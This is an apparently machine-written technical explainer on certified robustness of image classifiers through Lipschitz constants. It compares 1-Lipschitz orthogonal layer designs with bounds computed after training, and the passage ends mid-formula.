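# Lipschitz networks with exact product bounds compared with ordinary networks certified afterwards

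## What does a Lipschitz constant certify?

A Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the constant is 3, moving the input by one unit moves the output by at most three. For a neural network that classifies images, the constant can be used to prove that no small change to the image will alter the prediction, provided the network scores one class well above the others and its scores change only slowly as the image changes. The two main ways to get a usable constant differ in when the work is done. One is to design every layer so that the whole network is guaranteed to have a small constant. The other is to train the network as usual and then calculate how far its output can move, which takes more computation.

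Proofs are useful because trained networks are fragile. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a network label it differently. They found changes that a person could hardly see for every network they studied. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a whole series of their altered photographs "ostrich". Such an altered input is called an adversarial example, and the change is called an adversarial perturbation. Many defences followed. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reports that a defence is usually shown to withstand the known attacks, and then a stronger or merely better-tuned attack weakens it. A proof covers all attacks within the stated distance, including those that nobody has invented yet.

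### Distances, layers and the product bound

To define that distance, we treat an image as a list of n pixel values between 0 and 1, and the perturbation as a list δ of changes to them. The ℓ2 norm of δ is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change. The two norms describe rather different threats. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs, has 3,072 values. The usual ℓ2 benchmark radius is 36/255, or 0.141, which lets an attacker change one value by 36 of the 255 brightness steps, or every value by about two thirds of a step. An ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 values by two steps each. That perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about 0.43, three times the ℓ2 benchmark radius.

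The networks discussed here are mostly ReLU networks, which alternate linear layers with ReLUs (rectified linear units). A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a constant vector, and the ReLU then replaces every negative entry with zero. The last linear layer has no ReLU after it. Its outputs are the scores F₁(x), F₂(x) and so on, one per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

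Bounding the Lipschitz constant of one such layer is easy. The added vector cancels when one subtracts the outputs for two different inputs, so only W matters, and the most that W can stretch an ℓ2 distance is its largest singular value, the spectral norm ‖W‖₂. The ReLU never increases a distance. And if one function stretches distances by at most a and the next by at most b, the two in sequence stretch them by at most ab, an inequality that Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove for every ℓp norm. For a network with K linear layers this gives

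Lipschitz constant of F ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ × ‖W₂‖₂ × … × ‖W_K‖₂.

The right-hand side is the product bound, which needs only one norm per layer. To get the corresponding bound for ℓ∞, one replaces the spectral norm with the matrix norm induced by ℓ∞, which is the largest sum of absolute values along any row (*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, 2018).

The problem is that products grow quickly. Szegedy and colleagues listed upper bounds for AlexNet's eight layers with weights that range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. The true constant may be far smaller. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) explains that the direction one layer stretches most may be one the previous layer cannot produce, and that ReLU and pooling steps tend to shrink distances.

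### The margin certificate

Call the score of the predicted class minus the highest other score the margin, m. Suppose the score function F has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most L. Then the prediction at x cannot change under any perturbation with

‖δ‖₂ < m / (√2 L).

The right-hand side is a certified radius. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved the result in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, and the proof here is slightly shorter. Let y be the predicted class, j any other class, and d = F(x + δ) − F(x) the change in the scores. By the definition of L, ‖d‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂. The lead of y over j changes by d_y − d_j, which is the inner product of d with a vector that has +1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the lead shrinks by at most √2‖d‖₂ ≤ √2 L‖δ‖₂. Since the lead was at least m, y stays ahead of every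 other class as long as √2 L‖δ‖₂ < m, and the prediction does not change.

The √2 corresponds to the worst case, in which the winner's score falls and the rival's rises by the same amount. For ℓ∞ perturbations, with L also measured in the ℓ∞ norm, the factor in Brau and colleagues' general formula is 2 instead of √2, because both scores can move by the full L‖δ‖.

With a margin of 0.5 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.354. With the same margin and L = 100, it is 0.0035, which is less than one brightness step in a single pixel value. Certifying the benchmark radius of 0.141 requires a margin of about 0.2 when L = 1 and about 20 when L = 100.

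The certified radius depends only on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant L. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies both the margin and L by 100, so the radius doesn't change. A network can therefore look confident and still be fragile. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin starts at 10.2 and drops to zero within a distance of about 0.07, which implies a Lipschitz constant above 100. On the same plot, a network with a constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

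A somewhat sharper certificate uses a separate Lipschitz constant for each rival class. If the difference F_y − F_j has Lipschitz constant L_yj, the radius is the smallest value of (F_y − F_j) / L_yj over all rivals j. No L_yj exceeds √2 L, so this radius is never smaller than the simple one and is often larger. Tsuzuku and colleagues used a version of this in their experiments, bounding the Lipschitz constant of the network up to its last layer and multiplying it by the distance between the two classes' rows in the last weight matrix.

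All of this depends on L being a true upper bound, which isn't guaranteed in practice. Power iteration, the standard way to compute a spectral norm, approaches the answer from below, so stopping early gives a value that is too small and a radius that is too large. The errors compound across layers, so an underestimate of 1% in each of twenty layers inflates the radius by about 22%. Brau and colleagues cite work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable flaws in the published code of one Lipschitz-based method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test set of handwritten digits at radius 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance for most of the test set.

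### Clean, attacked and certified accuracy

A certificate applies to one input, so researchers compare networks by averaging over a test set. They report three such averages. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Attacked accuracy is the share of test inputs that it still classifies correctly under a given attack. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which its prediction is proved robust at a stated radius.

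The correctness requirement matters because a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable. A network that ignores the image and always predicts "cat" has a Lipschitz constant of zero and an unlimited certified radius, but it is correct only on images of cats.

For a given network and radius, the true robust accuracy lies between the certified and the attacked figure. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), explains that attacks can overestimate robust accuracy because they can miss adversarial examples, while proof methods can underestimate it because they can fail on robust inputs. Attacked accuracy is therefore an upper bound on what any verifier can certify. The gap can be wide. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a 16-layer network on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Its accuracy was 96.38% on clean images and 86.90% under an attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.2. For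 more than half of the test images, they could guarantee a radius of 0.029, about a seventh of the attack's budget. Part of that gap may come from a weak attack (they ran it without random restarts) and part from a loose bound, but attacked and certified accuracy alone are not enough to tell how much each contributes.

### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier tries to prove that a network is robust at a given input and radius. It is complete if it fails only when an adversarial example exists, and incomplete if it can also fail because its method is too coarse. The margin certificate is incomplete because an input whose margin is too small for the formula may still be robust. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote, instead gives probabilistic guarantees because it estimates the vote by sampling.

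Complete verification would be preferable, but for ReLU networks it is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the size of the network, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) claimed this result and presented an early complete verifier. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired flaws in the proof. Their version makes clear that the difficulty lies in the ReLUs' on/off states. Each ReLU is either on (it passes its input through) or off (it outputs zero). When every state is fixed, the network is linear, and looking for an adversarial example in a region with flat sides, such as an ℓ∞ ball, is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently, but n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns.

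Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A certificate requires proving that none exists, and this complementary problem is coNP-complete.

Making the network simpler does not help much. Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one layer, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves the same for deep networks only four neurons wide. Accepting an approximate answer does not help much either. Li and colleagues note that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the true robust radius on every network. These are worst-case results, and verification can be easier in practice. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Enumerating all 2³⁰⁰ cases would have been hopeless, but their search could ignore many of the ReLUs.

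### Two approaches, and one in between

The first approach builds 1-Lipschitz networks. Each layer is designed so that its constant stays at most one throughout training, in many designs by keeping its weight matrix orthogonal, meaning that all its singular values equal one. The product bound is then 1, and the certificate is the margin between the two highest scores divided by √2, which takes a single pass through the network to compute. The difficulty is in training the network to have large margins. Brau and colleagues warn that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without attention to margins gives certificates that are correct but close to zero.

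The second approach takes an ordinary network and computes a bound after training. Some methods estimate the Lipschitz constant more tightly, either over all inputs or only in a small region around one input. Others skip the constant and directly bound the smallest margin within the ball, using semidefinite programming (convex optimisation over matrices), mixed-integer programming (which treats each ReLU's on/off state as a yes-or-no variable) or branch-and-bound (which splits the problem into cases until each is decided or time runs out). Computing the exact constant is not realistic for networks in general, since *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that this is NP-hard for two-layer ReLU networks in every ℓp norm. The methods therefore trade tightness against computing time. For instance, *SDP-CROWN* (2025) adds semidefinite programming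 to a faster method that passes linear bounds through the layers. It reports results for ℓ2 perturbations on networks with over two million parameters, where it describes traditional semidefinite methods as computationally infeasible.

A Lipschitz-regularised network lies between the two. It has standard layers, but its training includes a penalty that keeps their norms small. Lipschitz-margin training, the method of Tsuzuku and colleagues, is an early example. At each training step it computes an upper bound L and adds √2cL to the score of every wrong class, where c is the target certified radius. The loss is then small only when the right class wins by the margin needed to certify that radius, which training can achieve by raising margins or by lowering L. On a small network, the median certified radius rose from 0.012 with ordinary training to 1.02 with this method. *Certified Robustness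 via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) instead penalises small certified radii, which it estimates with the sharper form of the certificate that treats each rival class separately. The architecture of a regularised network doesn't fix its Lipschitz constant, so the constant still has to be bounded after training, either with the product of the layer norms or with a method that needs more computation.

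## When is the product of layer norms exact, and when is it loose?

The product bound takes little compute, but its tightness depends on the network. It equals the true Lipschitz constant for some networks and exceeds it by dozens of orders of magnitude for others. When the bound is too large, every certified radius computed from it is too small by the same factor.

The excess has two sources, which show up when one writes out the slope of a ReLU network. Near almost every input x, each ReLU is clearly on or clearly off, so the network is linear there. Its Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the scores with respect to the pixel values, is

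J(x) = W_K D_{K−1} W_{K−1} … D₁ W₁,

where D_k is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron of layer k that is on at x and a 0 for every neuron that is off. The Lipschitz constant of the network is the largest spectral norm that J(x) reaches over all such inputs. To get from there to the product bound, one replaces the norm of the matrix product by the product of the norms, and then replaces the norm of each D_k by 1. Both replacements can lose something.

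### Misaligned layers

Every weight matrix has an input direction that it stretches most. The product bound is exact only if each layer's output for that direction reaches the next layer in the direction that the next layer stretches most. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) express this condition in terms of singular vectors, with each activation layer having to map the top singular vector of one weight matrix onto the top singular vector of the next.

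The product bound can be loose even for a network with two inputs, such as one that applies W₁ = diag(3, 1/3), then a ReLU, then W₂ = diag(1/3, 3). Both matrices have spectral norm 3, so the product bound is 9. But the first layer triples the first coordinate and divides the second by three, and the second layer undoes both scalings. Multiplying by a positive number before a ReLU has the same effect as multiplying after it, so the whole network computes ReLU(x), whose Lipschitz constant is 1. If the two outputs are class scores with a margin of 0.5, the product bound gives a certified radius of 0.5 / (9√2) = 0.039, while the true constant gives 0.354.

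Replacing the 3s with 1,000s leaves the function unchanged but raises the bound to a million. In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent whose product bound is arbitrarily large. Rescaling can also lower the bound. They took a three-layer network trained on MNIST, with a product bound of 26.78, and searched numerically for the neuron rescaling that minimized the bound. This gave 21.94 in 31 seconds. A semidefinite method took almost five minutes to reach 17.88, so undoing bad scaling accounted for more than half of the improvement on this network.

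The diagonal example is contrived, but we should expect misalignment in high dimensions, where two random directions are nearly perpendicular. Scaman and Virmaux considered random top singular vectors for two neighbouring layers, and let the neurons between them be on or off in whatever pattern aligns the two best. The overlap still tends to only 1/π as the layers get wider. If each matrix has one singular value far above the rest, every join between layers then makes the product bound too large by a factor of about π, or about 100 in total for a network with five linear layers. They present this as the case where a tighter bound would help most. In real networks, the second singular value is often not much smaller than the first, and the singular vectors of different layers are not independent.

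### Neurons that are off

The second source of looseness is clearest when misalignment is impossible, as in a network with one neuron per layer. Kuang and colleagues give the example y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y). The product bound is a million, but the true constant is 0 because y is never negative and so z is always 0.

The product bound ignores biases, the constants that a layer adds before its ReLUs, even though they decide where each neuron turns on. For example, the sum of d copies of ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − b) is a network with 2d hidden neurons. Each of its two linear layers has norm √(2d), so the product bound is 2d for every b. If b = 0, the terms cancel and the function is zero everywhere, so its true Lipschitz constant is 0. If b = 1, the function has slope d between 0 and 1, where the positive terms are rising and the negative terms have not started. The true constant is d, half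 the bound, for every nonzero b. Methods that bound the constant using only the weights and the activation's range of slopes also ignore the biases.

One might hope to remove this looseness by trying every on/off pattern and keeping the worst. But some patterns never occur. Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks*, give a small network that illustrates the point:

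f(x, y) = −ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x) + ReLU(2x − y).

The network's product bound is about 5.13. The largest slope over all on/off patterns is √8 (about 2.83), which occurs with the first two neurons on and the third off. But the first two neurons receive opposite inputs, so they are never on together, and the true Lipschitz constant is √2 (about 1.41).

Adding ReLUs can make a network steeper as well as flatter. The function |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and without the ReLUs the two terms cancel to zero. Geuchen and colleagues show that even with three hidden neurons, the Lipschitz constant of a random ReLU network can exceed that of its linear counterpart by any factor, with positive probability. In *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, Combettes and Pesquet (2019) drew 1,000 random three-layer networks with at most ten neurons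 in a layer. The norm of the network averaged 37% of the product bound with every neuron on, and 45% with the worst on/off pattern. In these small networks, misalignment accounts for most of the gap between the norm and the product bound, and turning neurons off can close a little of it. If all the weights are non-negative, turning neurons off cannot increase the norm, because the worst pattern is the one with every neuron on.

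### How large the gap gets

The product bound gets looser with depth because the factors multiply. Scaman and Virmaux trained fully connected networks with 20 neurons per layer on a synthetic problem with two inputs, where a grid search closely approximates the true Lipschitz constant. They also trained convolutional networks on MNIST, where a grid search is infeasible, so they looked for steep points with simulated annealing, a randomised search that gives only a lower bound on the constant.

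| Linear layers | Synthetic data: product bound | Synthetic data: grid search | MNIST: product bound | MNIST: lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 6.6 | 174 | 25.5 |
| 5 | 134 | 7.1 | 790 | 22.2 |
| 7 | 295 | 6.5 | 12,141 | 43.6 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 4.5 million | 107.8 |

On the synthetic problem, the ratio of the product bound to the true Lipschitz constant grows from 5 at four layers to about 1,100 at ten. Most of that growth comes from the bound, since the true constant less than triples. A refined bound that accounts for misalignment between neighbouring layers lowers the ten-layer bound from 19,248 to 2,463. This reduces the ratio by a factor of only about 8, so most of the gap must come from something that comparing neighbouring layers misses.

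The MNIST ratios are harder to interpret. At ten layers the product bound is about 42,000 times the lower bound, but part of that gap is probably due to the search missing steeper slopes. On the ten-layer synthetic network, the same annealing method found a slope of only 5.8, while the grid search found 17.1. Scaman and Virmaux computed a product bound of 36 million for AlexNet, with different weights from those Szegedy and colleagues used, and left open how far it exceeds the true Lipschitz constant.

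Khromov and Singh (2023) made the comparison at a larger scale in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*. Their lower bound is the largest Jacobian norm over a set of data points. For ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, on 200,000 ImageNet photographs, the product bound was about 40 orders of magnitude above the lower bound. The product bound was already around 10²⁷ before training.

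A search over data points can miss steep places between them. To check, they took the 1,000 ImageNet images at which a smaller ResNet was steepest and measured the slope at a million mixtures of those images. The slopes rose by less than a factor of two. They also trained a classifier with two inputs, for which they could sample the whole input region densely. The training points gave a slope of 135.8, a million sample points gave 144.2, and the product bound was 389.1. The steepest places were near the decision boundary, where there were training points close by. So the lower bound seems a fair guide to how steep a network is around its data, but it can't be used in a certificate, which needs an upper bound.

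Training makes networks steeper, but it does not necessarily loosen the product bound in relative terms. In a fully connected network of width 256, Khromov and Singh found that the lower bound grew 63-fold during training and the product bound 66-fold. At width 65,536, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the product bound only 10-fold.

Proofs for random networks explain why width matters. Consider a network with d inputs, one output and a single hidden layer of N neurons, with random weights scaled so that the hidden layer preserves the length of its input on average. Geuchen and colleagues proved that its Lipschitz constant is of order √d, whatever the width. The output layer is a vector of N random weights with length about √N, so the product bound is at least of order √N. Making the network four times wider doubles the bound but does not change the order of the true constant. The gap again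 comes from misalignment, because for a given on/off pattern of the neurons, the d inputs can move the hidden layer in only d directions, and the output weight vector has a component of only about √d along them.

The gap between the product bound and the true Lipschitz constant grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓp-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, proved that the ℓ2 constant of a random ReLU network with L hidden layers and no biases is of order √(d ln(eL)). That expression rises by a factor of 1.8 between L = 1 and L = 10. But each added hidden layer has a spectral norm of about 2√2, so the nine extra layers multiply the product bound by about 11,600. The theorem concerns untrained weights and requires the width to grow with the sixth power of the depth, which is far from any practical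 design. The mechanism is fairly general, though. A layer that preserves the length of a typical vector can still nearly triple the length of a vector in its worst direction, and the product bound multiplies these worst-case factors together.

### When the bound is exact

The norm of a single matrix is exact, so the product bound can only become loose where linear layers meet. One way to avoid this is to make all the singular values of each matrix equal. Each matrix then stretches every direction equally, so the layers cannot be misaligned. Kuang and colleagues prove a version of this for a network without activations whose square weight matrices multiply to the identity. Its product bound equals the true constant of 1 if and only if the singular values within each matrix are all the same.

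With activations, the corresponding condition is on the Jacobian J_k of each layer, where a layer is now a linear map together with the activation that follows it. Suppose that J_k J_kᵀ = I wherever the Jacobian exists, so that the rows of J_k are perpendicular and have length one. This requires a weight matrix with perpendicular rows of length one, which cannot have more outputs than inputs. It also holds only if the activation preserves the length of gradients. MaxMin, an activation that sorts its inputs in pairs, does so because its Jacobian merely reorders the entries of a vector. For the whole network,

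J Jᵀ = J_K … J₂ (J₁ J₁ᵀ) J₂ᵀ … J_Kᵀ,

and the product collapses from the inside: J₁J₁ᵀ is the identity, then J₂J₂ᵀ is, and so on until J Jᵀ = I.

The lead of class y over class j has gradient Jᵀv, where v is the vector from the margin proof, with +1 for y and −1 for j. The squared length of this gradient is vᵀJJᵀv = vᵀv = 2, so the gradient of every score difference has length √2 at every input where it exists.

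Many methods that certify a network afterwards gain by estimating a local Lipschitz constant, since a network may be much flatter around one image than at its steepest point. But in this construction each score difference has a Lipschitz constant of exactly √2 in every ball, however small, so no local estimate can improve on the radius m/√2. Treating each rival class separately does not help either, because every pair of classes has the same constant. LipSDP, a semidefinite programming method for bounding the network's Lipschitz constant over all inputs, could at best return the bound of 1 that the construction already guarantees.

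All of this depends on the condition holding exactly, and common design choices break it. A layer wider than its input, for example, can preserve all distances, but its rows cannot all be perpendicular, and a later layer may discard some or all of its output. The layer that sends the number x to the pair (x/√2, x/√2) has norm 1, as does the layer that sends a pair (a, b) to (a − b)/√2. Applied in that order, they send every x to zero, so the product of the norms is 1 but the composition has norm 0.

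If ReLUs replace the activation and the weights stay orthogonal, the global constant may still be exactly 1, as it is when every weight matrix is the identity and all the inputs are positive. But the slope now varies from place to place. If half of the neurons in each layer are off and the gradient is spread evenly over them all, each ReLU removes half of the gradient's squared length. After ten such layers the gradient is 32 times shorter than the global constant allows, so a local estimate can give a much smaller constant.

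Finally, the product bound can be loose when layers are only almost orthogonal. Some constructions guarantee that no singular value exceeds one, which is enough for a valid certificate, but allow some to fall below one. The losses compound here too. If each of ten layers shortens the gradient by 5%, the final gradient is about 40% shorter than the bound allows, and a local estimate might recover some of that difference. Looseness should therefore be measured for each 1-Lipschitz design, even though the product bound is always 1.

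### An exact constant does not give an exact radius

Even a network that meets the condition perfectly can be more robust than its certificate guarantees. For example, a binary classifier with the single score f(x) = |x| + 1 predicts one class when f is positive and the other when f is negative. The slope is −1 left of zero and 1 right of it, so the Lipschitz constant is exactly 1 on every interval. A single score needs no factor of √2, so the certified radius at x = 3 is f(3)/1 = 4. But f is never less than 1, so the prediction never changes and the true radius is infinite.

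The certificate gives the distance at which the score would reach zero if it kept falling at the maximum rate. Starting from x = 3, the score falls at that rate only until x = 0, where it begins to rise again. A local Lipschitz estimate cannot detect this turn because the slope has the same magnitude on both sides. A method that bounds the minimum score directly would show that the score stays positive. So the argument above rules out better local Lipschitz constants for these networks, but verifiers that bound the score directly could still certify a larger distance.

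The radius is exact only if the score falls at the maximum rate all the way along some straight path from the input to the decision boundary. The signed distance function has this property everywhere. Its value at x is the distance to the nearest point of the other class, with a plus sign on one side of the boundary and a minus sign on the other. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) shows that this function is also 1-Lipschitz. If two points are on the same side, their distances to the other class differ by at most the distance between them, by the triangle inequality. If they are on opposite sides, the line joining them crosses the boundary, so their distances add up to at most its length.

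*Pay attention to your loss* (2021) points out that this score makes the certificate tight by construction for any classifier. Every binary classifier therefore has a 1-Lipschitz score that gives the same predictions and certifies the full distance to the boundary. In principle, restricting a classifier to 1-Lipschitz scores reduces neither its accuracy nor its certified radius.

That score is hard to find, because computing it requires the distances one wants to certify. *The Signed Distance Function* proposed learning it from labelled examples as a method of binary classification. Networks designed to approximate it are called signed distance classifiers. Brau and colleagues show that if the score is smooth and its gradient has length one throughout an open region containing the boundary, it equals the signed distance near the boundary. A piecewise linear network with gradients of length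 one nearly meets this condition, but it is not smooth at its kinks, where the score can switch from falling to rising, as |x| + 1 does at zero.

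## How are layers built so that the product bound is exact?

The product bound is exact when every weight matrix has perpendicular rows of length one and every activation preserves the length of gradients. In ordinary training, the first gradient step generally breaks the first property, because adding the update to an orthogonal matrix generally gives a matrix that is not orthogonal.

Brau and colleagues group the methods for making weight matrices orthogonal by where they act. One method adds a penalty to the training loss that pulls each weight matrix towards orthogonality, but the resulting matrices are only approximately orthogonal. Another lets the optimiser adjust a free matrix θ while the network uses Φ(θ), where Φ is a formula that turns almost any matrix into an orthogonal one. A third changes the optimiser so that each step leads from one orthogonal matrix to another. Most published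 layers use the second method. Training has to evaluate and differentiate Φ at every step, but once training ends, a dense layer can store Φ(θ) and run as fast as an ordinary one.

### Orthogonal matrices from free parameters

The Björck iteration starts from a matrix A₀ with spectral norm at most one and repeats

A_{i+1} = A_i (I + ½(I − A_iᵀA_i)).

Each step replaces every singular value s with s(3 − s²)/2 and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999. Small values take longer because each step multiplies them by only about 1.5, so 0.01 needs 13 steps to reach 0.98. No singular value exceeds one, so stopping early still gives a valid layer, but one that shrinks some directions a little.

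LOT (layer-wise orthogonal training) computes the limit of this process directly as θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2). This sets every singular value of θ to one but requires an inverse matrix square root. A variant that needs less computation uses the Cholesky decomposition θᵀθ = LLᵀ, where L is lower triangular, and replaces θ with θ(Lᵀ)⁻¹.

Two other formulas start from A = θ − θᵀ. This matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A, and it has perpendicular eigenvectors and purely imaginary eigenvalues iμ. The matrix exponential

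exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

turns each eigenvalue into e^(iμ), and the Cayley transform

(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

turns it into (1 − iμ)/(1 + iμ). Both numbers have absolute value one, so both formulas give orthogonal matrices. The exponential is the basis of skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC), which cut the series off after a few terms and accept a small error with a known bound. The Cayley transform is exact but has to invert a matrix as large as the layer. Both can produce rotations but not reflections.

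The block reflector (BRO) produces only reflections. It takes a matrix θ with fewer columns than rows and computes I − 2P, where P = θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ is the projection onto the column space of θ. Multiplying by I − 2P reverses every vector in that space and leaves perpendicular vectors unchanged, so it preserves the length of every vector exactly. The matrix to invert, θᵀθ, has only as many rows as θ has columns.

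### Why convolutions are harder

Image classifiers consist largely of convolutions. A convolution slides a small kernel, often 3 × 3 pixels, across the image and computes each output pixel from the input pixels under the kernel. If each pixel has c values, or channels, a 3 × 3 kernel holds a c × c matrix for each of its nine positions. The convolution is linear, so it can also be written as a single matrix, but that matrix is much larger than the kernel. An example in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (Prach and Lampert, 2022) is a 3 × 3 convolution with 32 channels on a 32 × 32 image. The kernel has 9,216 weights, while the full matrix has 32,768 rows and as many columns.

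An orthogonal kernel does not guarantee an orthogonal convolution, because neighbouring output pixels share input pixels. For example, the one-channel kernel (1/√2, 1/√2) has norm 1, but convolving with it multiplies a constant signal by √2 and reduces a signal that alternates between 1 and −1 to zero.

A small convolution on a single channel can preserve all distances only by shifting the image, perhaps with a change of sign. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) states this as a theorem for circular convolutions, which wrap around at the image's edges. The printed proof has a gap, because it uses only the facts that the kernel's entries sum to ±1 and their squares sum to 1. The kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) satisfies both but isn't a shift. The claim is still true if the kernel is at most half as wide as the image. To preserve distances, a kernel must be perpendicular to its shifted copies.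 If it has more than one nonzero entry, it can be shifted so that only the copy's first nonzero entry overlaps with the original's last. The inner product is then the product of those two entries, which isn't zero.

Orthogonal convolutions therefore need to mix channels to be useful. BCOP (block convolution orthogonal parameterisation) builds a k × k kernel from 1 × 2 and 2 × 1 convolutions and one orthogonal matrix that acts on each pixel. A two-pixel kernel preserves distances if its two matrices are P and I − P for a projection P, since it then moves some combinations of channels by one pixel and leaves the rest in place. Prach and Lampert consider BCOP computationally intensive because every small piece must be orthogonalised separately.

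SOC extends the exponential to convolutions by computing x + A∗x + A∗A∗x/2 + …, where A is now a skew-symmetric kernel and ∗ is convolution. Each term requires one more convolution, and *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Araujo, Havens and colleagues, 2023) puts the number at 6 to 12 per layer. A trained SOC layer must still compute these convolutions for every input, because the exponential can't be stored as a small kernel.

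The other route is to work with frequencies. The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of wave patterns, and a circular convolution acts on each frequency separately, multiplying the c channel values there by a c × c complex matrix. The transform preserves lengths, so the convolution is orthogonal exactly when all of these matrices are unitary, the complex version of orthogonal. A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 frequencies, and one can apply the Cayley transform, LOT or BRO to the matrix at each of them.

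The resulting kernel is usually as large as the image, so the layer cannot run as an ordinary 3 × 3 convolution. Even after training, when it can store the orthogonalised matrices, the layer must transform its input to frequencies and back on every pass. The number of matrices grows with the area of the image. Hu and colleagues add that complex-number arithmetic stops these layers from fully using the low-precision number formats that modern hardware is optimised for.

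### Layers with a norm of at most one

A certificate only requires that no singular value exceeds one. Prach and Lampert's almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) uses this freedom to avoid inverses and iterations altogether. It takes a free matrix W and rescales its columns, so that the layer computes WDx + b, where D is diagonal with entries

D_ii = (Σ_j |WᵀW|_ij)^(−1/2).

For any vector w, the squared length of Ww is at most Σ_ij |WᵀW|_ij |w_i||w_j|. Because 2ab ≤ a² + b², this sum is at most Σ_i (Σ_j |WᵀW|_ij) w_i². Setting w = Dv turns the last expression into Σ_i v_i², the squared length of v, so multiplying a vector by WD never lengthens it.

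If the columns of W are perpendicular, D scales each to length one and the layer preserves length. Otherwise the layer shrinks inputs in some directions. For the matrix with columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), the rescaled version has singular values 1 and 0.41. For a convolution, the scaling factors depend only on the kernel, so computing them takes no longer for larger images. AOL doesn't enforce orthogonality, but training favours it because other matrices narrow the range of scores the network can produce. Prach and Lampert inspected a trained layer and found JᵀJ close to the identity, with a few clear exceptions.

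Araujo and colleagues showed that AOL and several other layers follow from one condition. Let T be a diagonal matrix with positive entries such that T − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalue. This is a semidefinite condition, the kind that LipSDP passes to a numerical solver. Whenever it holds, both

x ↦ W T^(−1/2) x + b and x ↦ x − 2W T⁻¹ ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

are 1-Lipschitz. Each way of writing down a suitable T gives a linear layer and a residual one, which adds a correction to its own input.

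| Choice of T | Linear layer | Residual layer |
|---|---|---|
| ‖W‖₂² I | W divided by its norm | CPL (convex potential layer) |
| T_ii = Σ_j \|WᵀW\|_ij | AOL | SLL with all q_i = 1 |
| T_ii = Σ_j \|WᵀW\|_ij q_j/q_i | AOL with extra parameters | SLL (SDP-based Lipschitz layer) |

The numbers q_i > 0 are extra parameters that training can adjust. They let SLL choose among many valid matrices T.

For the residual layer, the simple bound is far too large. The input passes through with constant 1, and in CPL the correction has a constant of up to 2, so adding them gives 3. The true constant is at most 1 because the correction partly cancels the input. To see this, let d be the difference between two inputs, v = Wᵀd the change that reaches the ReLUs, and s the change in their outputs. A ReLU's output moves in the same direction as its input and by no more, so s_i² ≤ s_i v_i for every neuron. The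 squared distance between the two outputs is

‖d‖² − 4vᵀT⁻¹s + 4sᵀT⁻¹WᵀWT⁻¹s.

The condition on T makes the last term at most 4sᵀT⁻¹s. The whole expression is therefore at most ‖d‖² − 4Σ_i s_i(v_i − s_i)/T_ii, which never exceeds ‖d‖².

LipSDP uses the same inequality for ReLUs, but it searches numerically for the best multipliers after training. SLL has a valid solution built into its formula, so the tighter analysis adds almost no computation. This analysis covers only one layer at a time, so the certificate still multiplies constants of one across layers. That product is exact only if the layers preserve length, which they do when the weight matrix has perpendicular columns and T is chosen as in AOL. The Jacobian is then a reflection, as in BRO, except that the directions it reverses depend on the input.

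Araujo and colleagues' general condition also covers layers without the residual connection. Wang and Manchester's Sandwich layer satisfies it with equality. This layer computes

√2 AᵀΨ ReLU(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bx + b), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I,

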